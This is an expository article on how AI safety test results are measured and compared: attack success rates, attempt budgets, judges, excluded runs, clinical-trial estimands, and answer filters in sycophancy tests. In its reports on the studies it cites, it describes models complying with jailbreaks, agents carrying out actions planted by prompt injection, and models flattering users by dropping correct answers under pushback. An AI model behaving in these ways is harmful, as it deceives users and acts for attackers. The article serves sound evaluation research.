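# Comparing AI safety test results across models: stopping rules, attack budgets, filtered items and excluded runs

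## How a safety rate is produced and why two rates may not be comparable

Developers, academic groups and government institutes test AI language models for unsafe behaviour. In a typical test, a tester gives a model a list of harmful requests, counts the requests that the model carries out, and divides by the length of the list. Testers use the resulting percentage to compare different models, the same model before and after its developer adds a safeguard, or different methods of attack. Such a comparison assumes that both percentages measure the same thing, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that in many published cases they do not. The percentage depends on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model, and testers make different choices at nearly every step.

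Most of these tests look for jailbreaks, prompt injections or sycophancy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Prompt injection exploits the way untrusted text, such as a web page or an email that the model reads during a task, is mixed with instructions from someone the model is supposed to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to flatter or validate its users, even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information.

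### The parts of a safety test

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly ordinary test. They used eight attack methods to try to get three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to comply with 50 harmful requests, called goals. Each goal got between one and 25 attempts, depending on the method. A judge, in this case a program, decided whether each answer counted as a failure of the model. They then divided the number of goals with at least one failure by 50, the denominator.

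A safety test always runs the model with particular settings, including the standing instructions that precede the conversation (the system prompt) and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words (the temperature). In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded on 77% of goals with the developer's recommended template and on 47% without a system prompt.

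The choice of judge can matter even more. One judge that Nguyen and colleagues used was a program that marked an answer as a failure if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Another was a language model instructed to score how specific and convincing the answer was. On one family of attacks, the phrase list counted 144 failures in 150 cases (96.0%) and the language model counted 4 (2.7%). This disagreement alone does not show which judge was wrong, but when the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely restated the request in English, which hardly anyone would call compliance.

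### What the rate counts

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which at least one permitted attempt got the model to comply. ASR@k is the ASR when k attempts are allowed per goal. Both are shares of goals, not of attempts, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name can cause confusion about this. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals, and the model complies once on each of 20 goals and never on the other 30. ASR@10 is 20/50, or 40%. The share of attempts that succeeded is 20/500, or 4%.

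Some researchers instead use "ASR" for the share of attempts that succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried prompt injections against 13 models. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, so the overall rate is 3.2% if the 8,648 successes are divided by attempts, or 12.8% if they are divided by submissions.

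A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that, according to developers' own reports, prompt injections succeed about 50% of the time when the attacker has ten tries. Much of the gap between that rate and the 8.5% figure could come from the number of tries alone, so the two rates don't by themselves show that models became far safer in between.

### Repeated attempts and a reversed ranking

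Assume that every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, since independent probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is also the same for every goal, this is the expected ASR@k. Real goals differ in difficulty, which changes the shape of the curve and matters when choosing a budget. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p = 1%, so the chance of success rises from 1% on one attempt to about 60% within 90. With the competition's figures, a success chance of 8.5% per attempt becomes 59% within ten attempts, and 0.5% becomes 5%. So "8.5%" and "about half" could describe quite similar models, although the conversion is rough and the two figures came from different people, attacks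 and models.

Under this formula, different attempt limits alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A has p = 2% and its tester allows 100 attempts per goal, while Model B has p = 10% and its tester allows 10. The expected rates are 1 − 0.98^100 = 87% for A and 1 − 0.90^10 = 65% for B. Judged by these rates alone, B looks safer, even though each attempt on B is five times as likely to succeed.

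| Attempts per goal | Model A (p = 2%) | Model B (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

In every row B has the higher rate. The misleading comparison takes A's figure from the bottom row and B's from the middle one. (A would need 53 attempts per goal before its rate passed B's rate at ten.)

Real tests behave in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, without any attack method. With one answer per request, their language-model judge found no failures. With 100 answers per request at the same temperature, it found at least one failure on half of the requests; a rough check by hand gave 42%. On another model, Vicuna, the ranking of two attack methods reversed when the limits on answers changed. The first method scored 32% with one answer per goal, while the second scored 64% with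 up to 25. When both had at most five answers, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also cut the second method from five separate lines of search to one, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation.

The formula also assumes that attempts do not build on one another, but in an adaptive evaluation, later inputs depend on how the model answered earlier ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) argues that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt their strategy to the defence and spend considerable resources doing so. Such attackers defeated all 12 defences the paper examined, including some that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

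Adaptation can also change which model looks safer. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models against fixed and adaptive attacks on 1,024 tasks for AI agents that read web pages. When they tried each injection once, unmodified, it succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When they allowed up to 64 attempts, with a revision after each failure, the rates were 30.66% for Sonnet 5 and 65.23% for GPT-5.5. Both pairs of rates can be accurate, because resistance to a fixed set of inputs and resistance to a persistent, adaptive attacker are different quantities (in statistical terms, different estimands).

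### Ways a comparison goes wrong

Two models' safety rates may not be comparable if the models were tested on different items. For example, a sycophancy test might keep only the questions that a model answered correctly before the user pushed back. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would then be tested on a different, and probably harder, set than a model that answered 40 correctly.

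A safety rate's denominator can also depend on how often the model refuses to answer. When Chen and colleagues asked models to spot injections, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer on at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on clean HTML pages was 6.53% among the pages it answered, but 23.57% if each refusal counted as a false alarm. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 14.32%, so which of the two models has the lower rate depends on how refusals are counted.

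Attacks developed against one model tend to make other models look safer than they are. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, Alibaba's model, but had not transferred to any of the closed models in the competition. A test made up of those 95 attacks would show a huge difference in safety between Qwen and the closed models, mostly because of how the attacks were selected.

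Two success rates may not be comparable if the attacks had different budgets, meaning limits on the effort an attacker may put into one goal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per goal and a reported success rate of 89%, while its rival had one try per goal and a reported rate of 31%.

Stopping rules, which decide when testing of an item or a model ends, can bias the measured failure rate even when nobody intends it. If a model fails on 10% of attempts, a tester who stops at the first failure and divides failures by attempts will get about 26% on average over many such tests, while a tester who always makes 100 attempts will average 10%.

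Finally, testers exclude some runs, often for good reasons such as a crash or a timeout. If a model fails in 20 of 100 runs and the tester excludes 10 of those failures as technical faults, the failure rate falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90).

### Bias and noise

Each of these problems is a bias, a systematic distortion that would push the comparison the same way if the tester ran the test again. Sampling noise comes from chance, both in which goals were on the list and in which words the model produced that day. It can push the comparison either way, and its size is easy to estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent goals, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 goals. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval around the measured 50% runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two models that score 45% and 55% on such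 a list may well be equally safe.

Testing more goals reduces the noise, but slowly. Quadrupling the number of goals halves the standard error, so 600 goals would narrow the interval to roughly 46% to 54%. Common jailbreak lists hold only 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers test on as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues want larger lists, but they acknowledge that small ones keep research affordable and are enough when the difference between rates is large. For example, distinguishing 96% from 3% doesn't require 600 goals.

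Testing more goals doesn't reduce bias. If the testers had used 15,000 goals for each model, the intervals around 87% and 65% would extend less than one point either way, but the rates would still rank Model A and Model B in the wrong order on how well they resist a given number of attempts. The extra data would make matters slightly worse, because the narrow intervals would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

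A judge can bias a comparison even when the goals, budgets and stopping rules all match. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models truly comply on half of the goals and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but makes a different mix of errors. Their figures are consistent with a judge that catches 90% of real failures on one model and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, which gives a measured rate of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%. On the other model, those shares would be 76% and 16%, giving a measured rate of 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the models are equally safe.

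Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge's false alarms will count as successful attacks, because 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to false alarms too. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. A model that never complies will show an ASR of 1% with one attempt per goal and 63% with 100. Beyer and colleagues give this as a reason to separate tests with one attempt from tests with many. They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 24% that depended on the model under test, so using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. They recommend that researchers who introduce a new attack or defence read a sample of the answers themselves, perhaps 100, to check that the judge still works on them.

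## Stating the quantity to be compared before testing

Statisticians call the quantity a researcher wants to know the estimand, the method of calculating it from data the estimator, and the resulting number the estimate. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to comply with a request for a fraudulent email at least once in ten attempts. That likelihood is the estimand. The tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 such requests and divides the number of requests with at least one success by 50. This calculation is the estimator, and if it gives 40%, then 40% is the estimate.

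A test score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The tester's 40% is a reasonable estimate of either. If it describes only those 50 requests, it is uncertain only because the model's answers vary randomly, and repeating the test would reduce that uncertainty. An estimate for fraudulent emails in general also depends on which 50 requests were on the list, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work.

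### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues base their argument on the difference between estimates and estimands. They imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Saying that 65% is higher than 40% only describes what happened in the trial. Claiming that the new treatment would also help other patients is an inference from two estimates to two estimands. Calling the new treatment superior is also an evaluation, since side effects and cost might matter too. Calling a model safer because its attack success rate is lower likewise involves both an inference and an evaluation, and the rates are only evidence for them.

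In their view, such a comparison is sound if the estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate validly measures its estimand (measurement validity).

Their example of incoherence is a trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. If one patient in five died each year on either treatment, the new treatment would show 64% survival and the old one 51%, and adding patients would not close the gap. No reasonable medical study would do this, but the jailbreak comparison of 392 tries with a single try has the same flaw. Their resampling experiments suggest how much repeated tries alone can achieve.

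One proposal is for testers to make the estimand, the quantity to be compared, explicit by writing down a probabilistic threat model. The threat model includes a success criterion that defines which responses count as a failure of the tested model, a distribution of goals that describes the population of harmful requests, and conditions such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. For one attempt per goal, the estimand is the probability that the tested model's response to a request drawn from that distribution meets the criterion. For k attempts per goal, it is the probability that at least one of the k responses meets the criterion.

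Even "at least one" is ambiguous when an attack method consists of several prompt templates. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any template works on it, while others calculate a success rate for each template and report the highest. If one template works on half of the goals and another works on the other half, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations under the name "Top-1".

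A tester can't observe the success criterion or the distribution of goals directly, and has to use a judge in place of the first and a list of prompts in place of the second. The list may represent the goals poorly. For example, a set of 160 "harmful" prompts from a 2024 evaluation by Chu and colleagues includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The set also has ten prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly fine. A high success rate on those ten prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Making the criterion more precise doesn't by itself solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be a perfectly precise criterion, but it wouldn't measure harm.

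The judge can also distort a comparison when the estimands match. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe models have measured rates of 46% and 60%. If α is the true rate, t is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate with one attempt per goal is tα + f(1 − α), so α = (measured rate − f)/(t − f). A tester can estimate t and f for each model by checking its answers by hand, then correct the rates: (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for one model and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the other. The correction becomes unreliable when t and f are close, because it divides any error by a small number. It also requires checking the judge separately on each model, which researchers rarely report doing. In one published case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based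 judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Whether every model should face the same test inputs depends on the quantity being compared. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends identical scoring in every comparison but is more flexible about how testers obtain the answers, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The document mostly concerns tests of capability and leaves out red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but the same distinction applies there. A comparison of resistance to a particular list of malicious emails should give every model the same emails, while a comparison of resistance to a skilled attacker with 100 attempts should let the attacker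 write different emails for each model.

### The framework from clinical trials

Medical researchers have had similar trouble with unclear quantities. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of randomised trials published in 2020, in which 98% of the reports did not try to describe what the treatment effect represented. In 54% of the trials, readers could not work this out from the methods. The paper gives the example of a trial of baricitinib, a drug for eczema. The трial's result described the drug's effect in a hypothetical world where nobody stopped taking it or received rescue therapy, because the researchers had discarded measurements taken after either event and their statistical model implicitly filled the gaps. A reader might instead expect the result to show what the drug would do in ordinary practice, since the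 analysis included every patient.

The standard remedy is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines with drug regulators and the industry. The US Food and Drug Administration issued the text as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under this framework, researchers first choose the estimand, which is the quantity they want to estimate. They then choose a method of analysis that fits it, followed by further analyses to check how much the result depends on the method's assumptions.

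An estimand in this framework has five attributes. The first four are the treatments, the population of patients, the variable (the outcome researchers record for each patient) and the summary measure, such as a difference in average scores. The fifth is how researchers will handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what the measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, a patient might stop the treatment, switch to another or die.

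The ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Mitroiu, Oude Rengerink and colleagues (2020), in *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation*, illustrate several of them with a trial of a pain treatment in which some patients take additional painkillers:

- Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use everyone's pain scores, whether or not they took the painkillers.
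- Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the scores would have been without the painkillers.
- Under a composite strategy, taking painkillers becomes part of the outcome. A patient who takes them might get the worst possible score.
- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, only the scores from before the painkillers count.
- Under a principal-stratum strategy, the result applies only to a group such as the patients who would not have needed painkillers.

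A useless treatment could look good under the treatment-policy strategy, because its patients would take more painkillers and report less pain. That may still be the right strategy if the question is how much pain patients will feel in practice. The FDA text does not prescribe one strategy for every trial, but it says some hypothetical questions might be hard to justify, such as how well a drug would work if patients who stopped because of its side effects had kept taking it.

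Regulators in Europe, the United States and several other places now require companies to include estimands in their applications. But *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting trials, describes estimands without requiring them, because the people revising the checklist could not reach consensus.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

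The ICH's original 1998 guideline distinguishes two ways of choosing which patients to count. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never took the treatment properly. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients who followed the plan closely enough. The guideline warns that bias in a per-protocol analysis "may be severe", because whether patients follow the plan may depend on both the treatment and how well they are doing.

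Suppose 100 patients receive a useless drug and 100 receive a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. The drug has unpleasant side effects, and the 20 sickest patients in its group stop taking it. None of those 20 recover. In an intention-to-treat analysis, the recovery rate is 50% in both groups. In a per-protocol analysis, if everyone in the placebo group follows the plan, the rate is 50 of 80, or 62.5%, for the drug and 50% for the placebo.

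Readers also can't tell what a per-protocol analysis estimates unless the researchers say so. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers may use one to estimate either the effect if all patients had complied or the effect among the patients who would have complied.

Researchers running a trial usually can't give a patient both treatments under the same circumstances, so they rely on random assignment to make the two groups similar. A tester comparing two models has the advantage of being able to give both the same list of goals. The equivalent of intention-to-treat analysis is to keep every goal on that list in the denominator for both models. If the tester drops goals because of how one model behaved, the lists no longer match, and the comparison has the same problem as the drug trial.

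Counting every run can also mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds against Model A in 30% of the runs in which the model reads the malicious text, and against Model B in 50%. If each model fails to read the text in 40% of its runs, the success rates over all runs are 18% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The smaller gap makes it harder to show that A is safer, which is a fairly cautious error, but it makes it easier for a developer to show that a new model is *no less safe* than an old one. The 1998 guideline makes the same point about trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, and generally recommends planning both analyses.

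### Filling in the attributes for a prompt-injection test

In a model comparison, the models correspond to the treatments in a clinical trial and the goals correspond to the patients, but the treatment includes more than the model. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* makes a similar point about internet therapy, where the program is typically only the main part of a regimen that also includes, for example, emergency procedures. For AI agents, Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, counts the tools, the surrounding software, the stopping rule and the budget as part of what the score describes. To make a claim about the model alone, a tester would need further evidence, such as results for several models in each of several set-ups.

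The population has to be one on which every model has results. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, includes 19 models, but each task was tested on between 12 and 19 of them. The researchers don't fill in the missing results, and they warn readers to consider the differences in coverage when comparing tasks. The weight given to each kind of task also affects the comparison. Huang discusses two coding agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 problems, a difference of two problems. The first might not still lead if every software project counted equally, however many problems it contributed.

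Harmful requests often have no obvious population to sample from. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the requests that people actually send to a deployed system a defensible population, but many lists reflect fairly arbitrary decisions about what to include. With such a list, a claim about the listed goals is easier to defend than one about harmful requests in general.

The choice of variable can greatly affect how easily an attack counts as successful. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Many other injection tests require only the action. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, separately checks the user's task and the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses AgentDojo with two definitions of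 success. The strict one requires the agent to complete the attacker's action with the required details, such as the right account number. The relaxed one also counts failed attempts at the action.

The summary measure is usually a difference between two rates, but a ratio can give a very different impression. A fall from 2% to 1% is a drop of one percentage point, but it also halves the rate. It also helps to say in advance how large a difference would matter. Huang used a margin of two percentage points to compare the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 39 of the 45 possible pairs were too close to call.

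A complete specification for a test modelled on AgentDojo might look like this:

| Attribute | Choice for the test |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Model A or Model B, with the same system prompt, tools and safeguards, against an attacker who has ten attempts and sees the agent's final reply |
| Population | 200 listed pairs of a user's banking task and an attacker's goal |
| Variable | Whether the agent completes the attacker's action with the required details in at least one attempt |
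| Intercurrent event | The agent gives up on the user's task in every attempt before opening the document that contains the injection; the pair still counts, as an unsuccessful attack |
| Summary measure | The percentage of pairs with a successful attack on A, minus the percentage for B |

This intercurrent event is realistic. *Render Before Reading* reports trials in which no attack succeeded under the default system prompt, but the researchers found from the transcripts that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. To reduce these delays, they used another prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own. An attack success rate of zero that results from such delays is little evidence of whether the agent can resist an injection when it does act.

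Suppose Model A gives up in this way on 60 of the 200 pairs, and attacks succeed on 28 of the other 140. Model B always opens the document, and attacks succeed on 36 of the 200. Different strategies for the intercurrent event then give different winners:

| Strategy | What the rate counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Successful attacks, whether or not the agent opened the document | 14% | 18% |
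| Hypothetical | Successful attacks if the agent had always opened the document | 20%, if the 60 pairs are like the rest | 18% |
| Composite | Successful attacks and abandoned tasks together | 44% | 18% |

(The while-on-treatment strategy gives the same result as treatment policy here, because an agent that has given up won't carry out the attacker's action later.)

The specification above uses the treatment-policy strategy, which suits a bank that wants to know how often attackers would succeed against each agent as it is. A developer who plans to make Model A more persistent would care more about the hypothetical rate. The composite rate might suit a customer who needs an agent that is both safe and useful.

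The hypothetical rate is also the least certain, because nobody saw what Model A would have done with the 60 documents. Suppose attacks on Model B succeeded on 25% of those 60 pairs and 15% of the others. The 60 pairs would then seem riskier than average, and 20% is probably too low for Model A. If Model A's rate rose in the same proportion as Model B's, attacks would succeed on a third of the 60 pairs, and its overall rate would be 24%.

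The main reason to fix the estimand beforehand is that each strategy is defensible for some purpose, so a tester who chooses among them after seeing the results can often choose which model wins. Researchers who change the estimand during a clinical trial should usually amend the protocol, and the FDA warns that such changes can damage the trial's credibility. A tester can also report the other rates, provided that readers can tell which one the tester chose in advance. Unlike an agent giving up, a crash in the testing software leaves the tester without a result they still need.

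### Tests that only look for a failure

Much red teaming is done for purposes other than measuring a rate, such as finding out whether and how a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that this work is valuable as an "existence proof" and say their argument does not apply to it. Anthropic has likewise described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can lead to automated, quantitative tests.

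Showing that a model can leak a password probably doesn't require an estimand, because one genuine leak is enough, however many attempts were made. The tester still needs a clear success criterion and a record of the conditions, or nobody will know what the example proves. Dziemian and colleagues' finding that all 13 models in their competition were vulnerable would stand even if each model had failed only once, but their ranking of the models does need an estimand.

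A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a successful attack. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, because at a true rate of 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. If only 30 attempts are made and all fail, the limit is about 10%. These limits apply only to attempts like those the tester made.

The exemption also ends once someone uses the findings to compare models. "We broke Model A but not Model B" contains no percentages, but it suggests that B is safer. It would be poor evidence of that if the team spent 40 hours on A and four on B. In *Red Teaming*, an earlier version of their paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. They later took a more permissive position and explained what would make such a comparison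 legitimate, which is more useful to a tester.

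## Choosing the items and the filter to initially correct answers

After stating what a rate should measure, the tester chooses which items to use. In a sycophancy test, an item usually consists of a question and a line of pushback. The tester asks the question, disputes the model's answer or suggests a different one, and records whether the model changes its answer.

The choice of pushback alone can decide which model looks safer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with one line of pushback and a request to answer again. To isolate the effect of the pushback, they also ran a control that deleted it and kept every other word. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude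 Haiku 4.5 did so 13 points more often. When the user only mildly disputed the verdict, the effects were 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Haiku 4.5. Across the ten models in the main analysis, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated.

Small changes in the wording of the pushback also affect results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a particular answer in the pushback raised the share of replies that matched it by between 14 and nearly 50 percentage points. A comparison of sycophancy therefore needs the same pushback for every model.

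A wrong answer after pushback is weak evidence of sycophancy if the model would have been wrong anyway. Many testers therefore use a baseline-correct filter, which keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly before any pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 462 questions about images, including clock faces and pathology slides. Researchers who count how many rounds of pressure a model withstands use the same filter. It makes sense for testing one model, but in a comparison it gives each model a different set of questions.

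### How the filter can penalise the better model

Suppose a tester asks two models 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. The models are equally sycophantic, meaning that pushback makes each abandon 10% of its correct answers to easy questions and 50% of its correct answers to hard ones. Before pushback, the weak model answers 450 easy questions and 50 hard ones correctly, while the strong model answers all 500 easy questions and 400 hard ones correctly.

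| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions first answered correctly | 450 | 500 |
| Hard questions first answered correctly | 50 | 400 |
| Flips on easy questions (10%) | 45 | 50 |
| Flips on hard questions (50%) | 25 | 200 |
| Flip rate after the filter | 70/500 = 14% | 250/900 = 28% |

The strong model looks twice as sycophantic because hard questions make up 44% of its test and only 10% of the weak model's. Each figure is a conditional rate, calculated only on the questions the model first answered correctly, so the model's own ability affects which questions count. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their models faced partly different questions, and they report proportions to keep the results comparable. But proportions adjust only for the number of questions, not for their difficulty.

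Using a fixed denominator, which means dividing every model's count by the same number of items, doesn't fairly measure how easily each model gives way. Dividing the flips by all 1,000 questions gives 7% for the weak model and 25% for the strong one. These rates measure how often pushback turns a correct answer into a wrong one on this list, which may be useful to someone who wants to know how much damage pushback does. But the 500 questions the weak model had already answered wrongly count in its favor, and a model that got everything wrong would score 0%, the best possible rate.

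The tester could instead count the answers that remain correct after the pushback. The weak model keeps 430 (43%) and the strong model keeps 650 (65%), so the strong model is now ahead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar measure that researchers use to test image classifiers, called "robust accuracy". It is the share of all images in a dataset that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image by a limited amount. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore combines ability with resistance to attack, and a model can outscore another through ability alone.

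### Truncation by death

Statisticians know this problem from medical trials, where they call it truncation by death. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006), Donald Rubin considers a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes the outcome for such patients as undefined, whereas a patient whose questionnaire was lost still has a score that nobody recorded. Similarly, a model that starts with a wrong answer has no correct answer to abandon.

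Comparing only survivors can be badly misleading. Suppose that out of every 100 patients, 60 would survive with or without a drug, 20 would survive only with it, and 20 would die either way. The drug raises quality of life from 70 to 75 for the first 60. The 20 it saves are very ill and score 30. The average among survivors is then about 64 with the drug and 70 without it, so the drug seems to make life worse, although it saved 20 people and helped the other 60. The strong model in the sycophancy example has the same disadvantage, because it initially gets more difficult items right and those items then count toward its average.

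Giving dead patients a score of zero would produce averages of 51 with the drug and 42 without. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes such a composite outcome as well defined, but points out that it mixes the drug's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome. A fixed denominator in a sycophancy test similarly mixes a model's initial accuracy with its sycophancy. Whether initial errors help or hurt the model's score depends on what the tester counts. Zero is the worst possible quality of life, but zero flips is the best possible sycophancy score, so the weak model's errors helped it when the tester counted flips and hurt it when the tester counted correct answers.

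Frangakis and Rubin proposed another approach, principal stratification, in 2002. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, whichever one they actually receive. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* gives the four groups plain names, and each has a counterpart in a comparison of two models:

| Group | Patients | Questions | Number in the example, if nested |
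|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | Survive with or without the treatment | Both models first answer correctly | 500 |
| Protected | Survive only with the treatment | Only the strong model does | 400 |
| Harmed | Survive only without the treatment | Only the weak model does | 0 |
| Never-survivors | Die either way | Neither model does | 100 |

Quality of life can be compared under both treatments only for the always-survivors, the patients who would survive under either one. The corresponding questions are those that pass the filter for every model in the comparison, and they form the common subset. If the strong model correctly answered every question that the weak model did, the common subset holds 450 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and each model flips on 70 of the 500, or 14%.

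Medical researchers can't identify the always-survivors, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that random assignment reveals how many patients survive under each treatment but not how many would survive under both. Researchers therefore need further assumptions, such as that the treatment never causes a death, which would mean the "harmed" group is empty. But a tester who gives both models the same list can see which questions belong to the common subset and check nesting instead of assuming it.

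### What the common subset needs and costs

A common subset doesn't require nesting, but nesting affects which questions it includes. If the two models' successes on hard questions were unrelated, they would share about 40 hard questions instead of 50, and each would flip on 13% of the subset. Their rates would still match because the example assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on whether a question is easy or hard.

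This assumption may well be false. The hard questions that a weak model can answer are probably among the easier ones for the strong model. If the strong model flipped on only 20% of the 50 shared hard questions, its rate on the common subset would be 11%, against 14% for the weak model. That difference matters to someone who will only ask questions that both models can answer. But it doesn't show that the strong model is less inclined to defer to users when both are equally unsure, since the same question can be easy for one model and hard for the other.

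Comparing models on the common subset also requires that their first answers reflect what they know, and the results support claims only about the kind of question in the subset. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a related objection to principal stratification, that an effect on a small group of patients may be of unclear use in making decisions.

The study by Islam and colleagues shows how much the subset can matter. Only 127 of their 462 questions passed the filter for all five models. They left out the only clock question among those 127, so the matched comparison used 126. In the single-turn test, one prompt contained both the question and the user's wrong claim, and judges decided whether the model's written reasoning gave way to the claim.

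| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Sycophancy rate on those questions | Rate on the 126 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 214 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 251 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 285 | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 300 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 308 | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The models rank the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1.00. In a multi-turn test, where the pushback came after the model had answered, the correlation was 0.90. With only five models, this means two neighbours in the ranking, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, swapped places. Islam and colleagues conclude that the common subset supports their comparison, which seems right for the ranking.

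The sizes of the differences are less certain. Switching to the shared questions changed rates by up to 20 points in the single-turn test and 22.5 in the multi-turn one. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were half a point apart on their own questions and ten points apart on the shared ones. The filter tends to make less accurate models look better, and in this study those models were also more sycophantic, so the filter may have hidden part of the gap. Mistral's rate fell by only 7 points on the shared questions, while Grok's fell by 20.

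Some of the fall probably came from a change in the mix of topics. Questions about racial stereotypes, on which every model was least sycophantic, made up 22% of the original list but half of the common subset. A single weak model can also remove a whole topic from the comparison. Clock-reading dropped out because Mistral read only one clock correctly, although the other models read between 9 and 17.

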